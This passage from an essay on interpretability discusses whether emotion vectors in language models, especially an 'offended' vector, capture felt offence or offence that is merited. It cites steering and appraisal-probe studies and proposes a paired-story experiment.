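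Other work suggests that such representations aren't limited to one model or language. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports directions for emotions that are consistent across datasets and languages. Steering towards an emotion was least effective in Hindi, but still produced an average shift of roughly 50%. But a vector may represent more than the emotion it is labelled with. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering Qwen, a Chinese model, with emotion vectors also activated Chinese-language tokens.

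Some philosophers distinguish offence from anger, so it also matters how a vector for offence relates to its neighbours. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) points out that successfully transferring single vectors between models doesn't show that a group of related concepts keeps its internal structure. An "offended" vector that worked in two models might be distinct from "angry" in one and almost the same in the other.

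These are representations of emotions, and none of the 171 words names a value such as "offensive". The "offended" stories needed only a character who took offence, whether or not anything merited it. A story about the scholar who feels insulted by a polite correction would have qualified, but one about the cruel town's jokes would not, because nobody there takes offence. The "offended" vector is therefore unlikely to represent merited offence by itself, though it could give such a representation the connection it needs to the emotion.

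The Tylenol result comes closer to showing that a model can represent what merits an emotion. The user expresses no fear, and Sofroniew and colleagues think the "terrified" vector reflects the model's assessment of the situation. When another user asked for ways to maximise engagement among young, lower-income players who were spending heavily on a game of chance, the "angry" vector was active as the model reasoned about how this would exploit them. But most informed people would be alarmed by the overdose and many would be angry about the game, so neither case shows whether the vectors represent the emotion a situation merits or the one it usually causes. The vectors may also partly reflect the tone of the reply the model is about to write.

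*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the steps that might lead a model to an emotion. It draws on appraisal theory, which holds that people reason about emotional situations by making judgments, called appraisals, about matters such as who is to blame. Probes for these appraisals suggest that the models' representations of emotion have a psychologically plausible structure. Appraisals are a more promising place than emotion vectors to look for a representation of what merits offence, because whether offence at a remark is warranted depends partly on who is to blame for it. However, a model could still use appraisals only to predict what somebody will feel.

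Researchers could try to separate merit from felt offence with pairs of stories in which both characters take equal offence but only one has been slighted. Subtracting the average activity on one set from the average on the other would cancel out much of what the stories share, including the felt offence. If activity along the resulting direction was also high for the cruel town's jokes, where nobody takes offence, the direction would be a much better candidate for a representation of merit than the "offended" vector. However, somebody would have to decide which characters had really been slighted, so the direction might represent that person's judgment instead.
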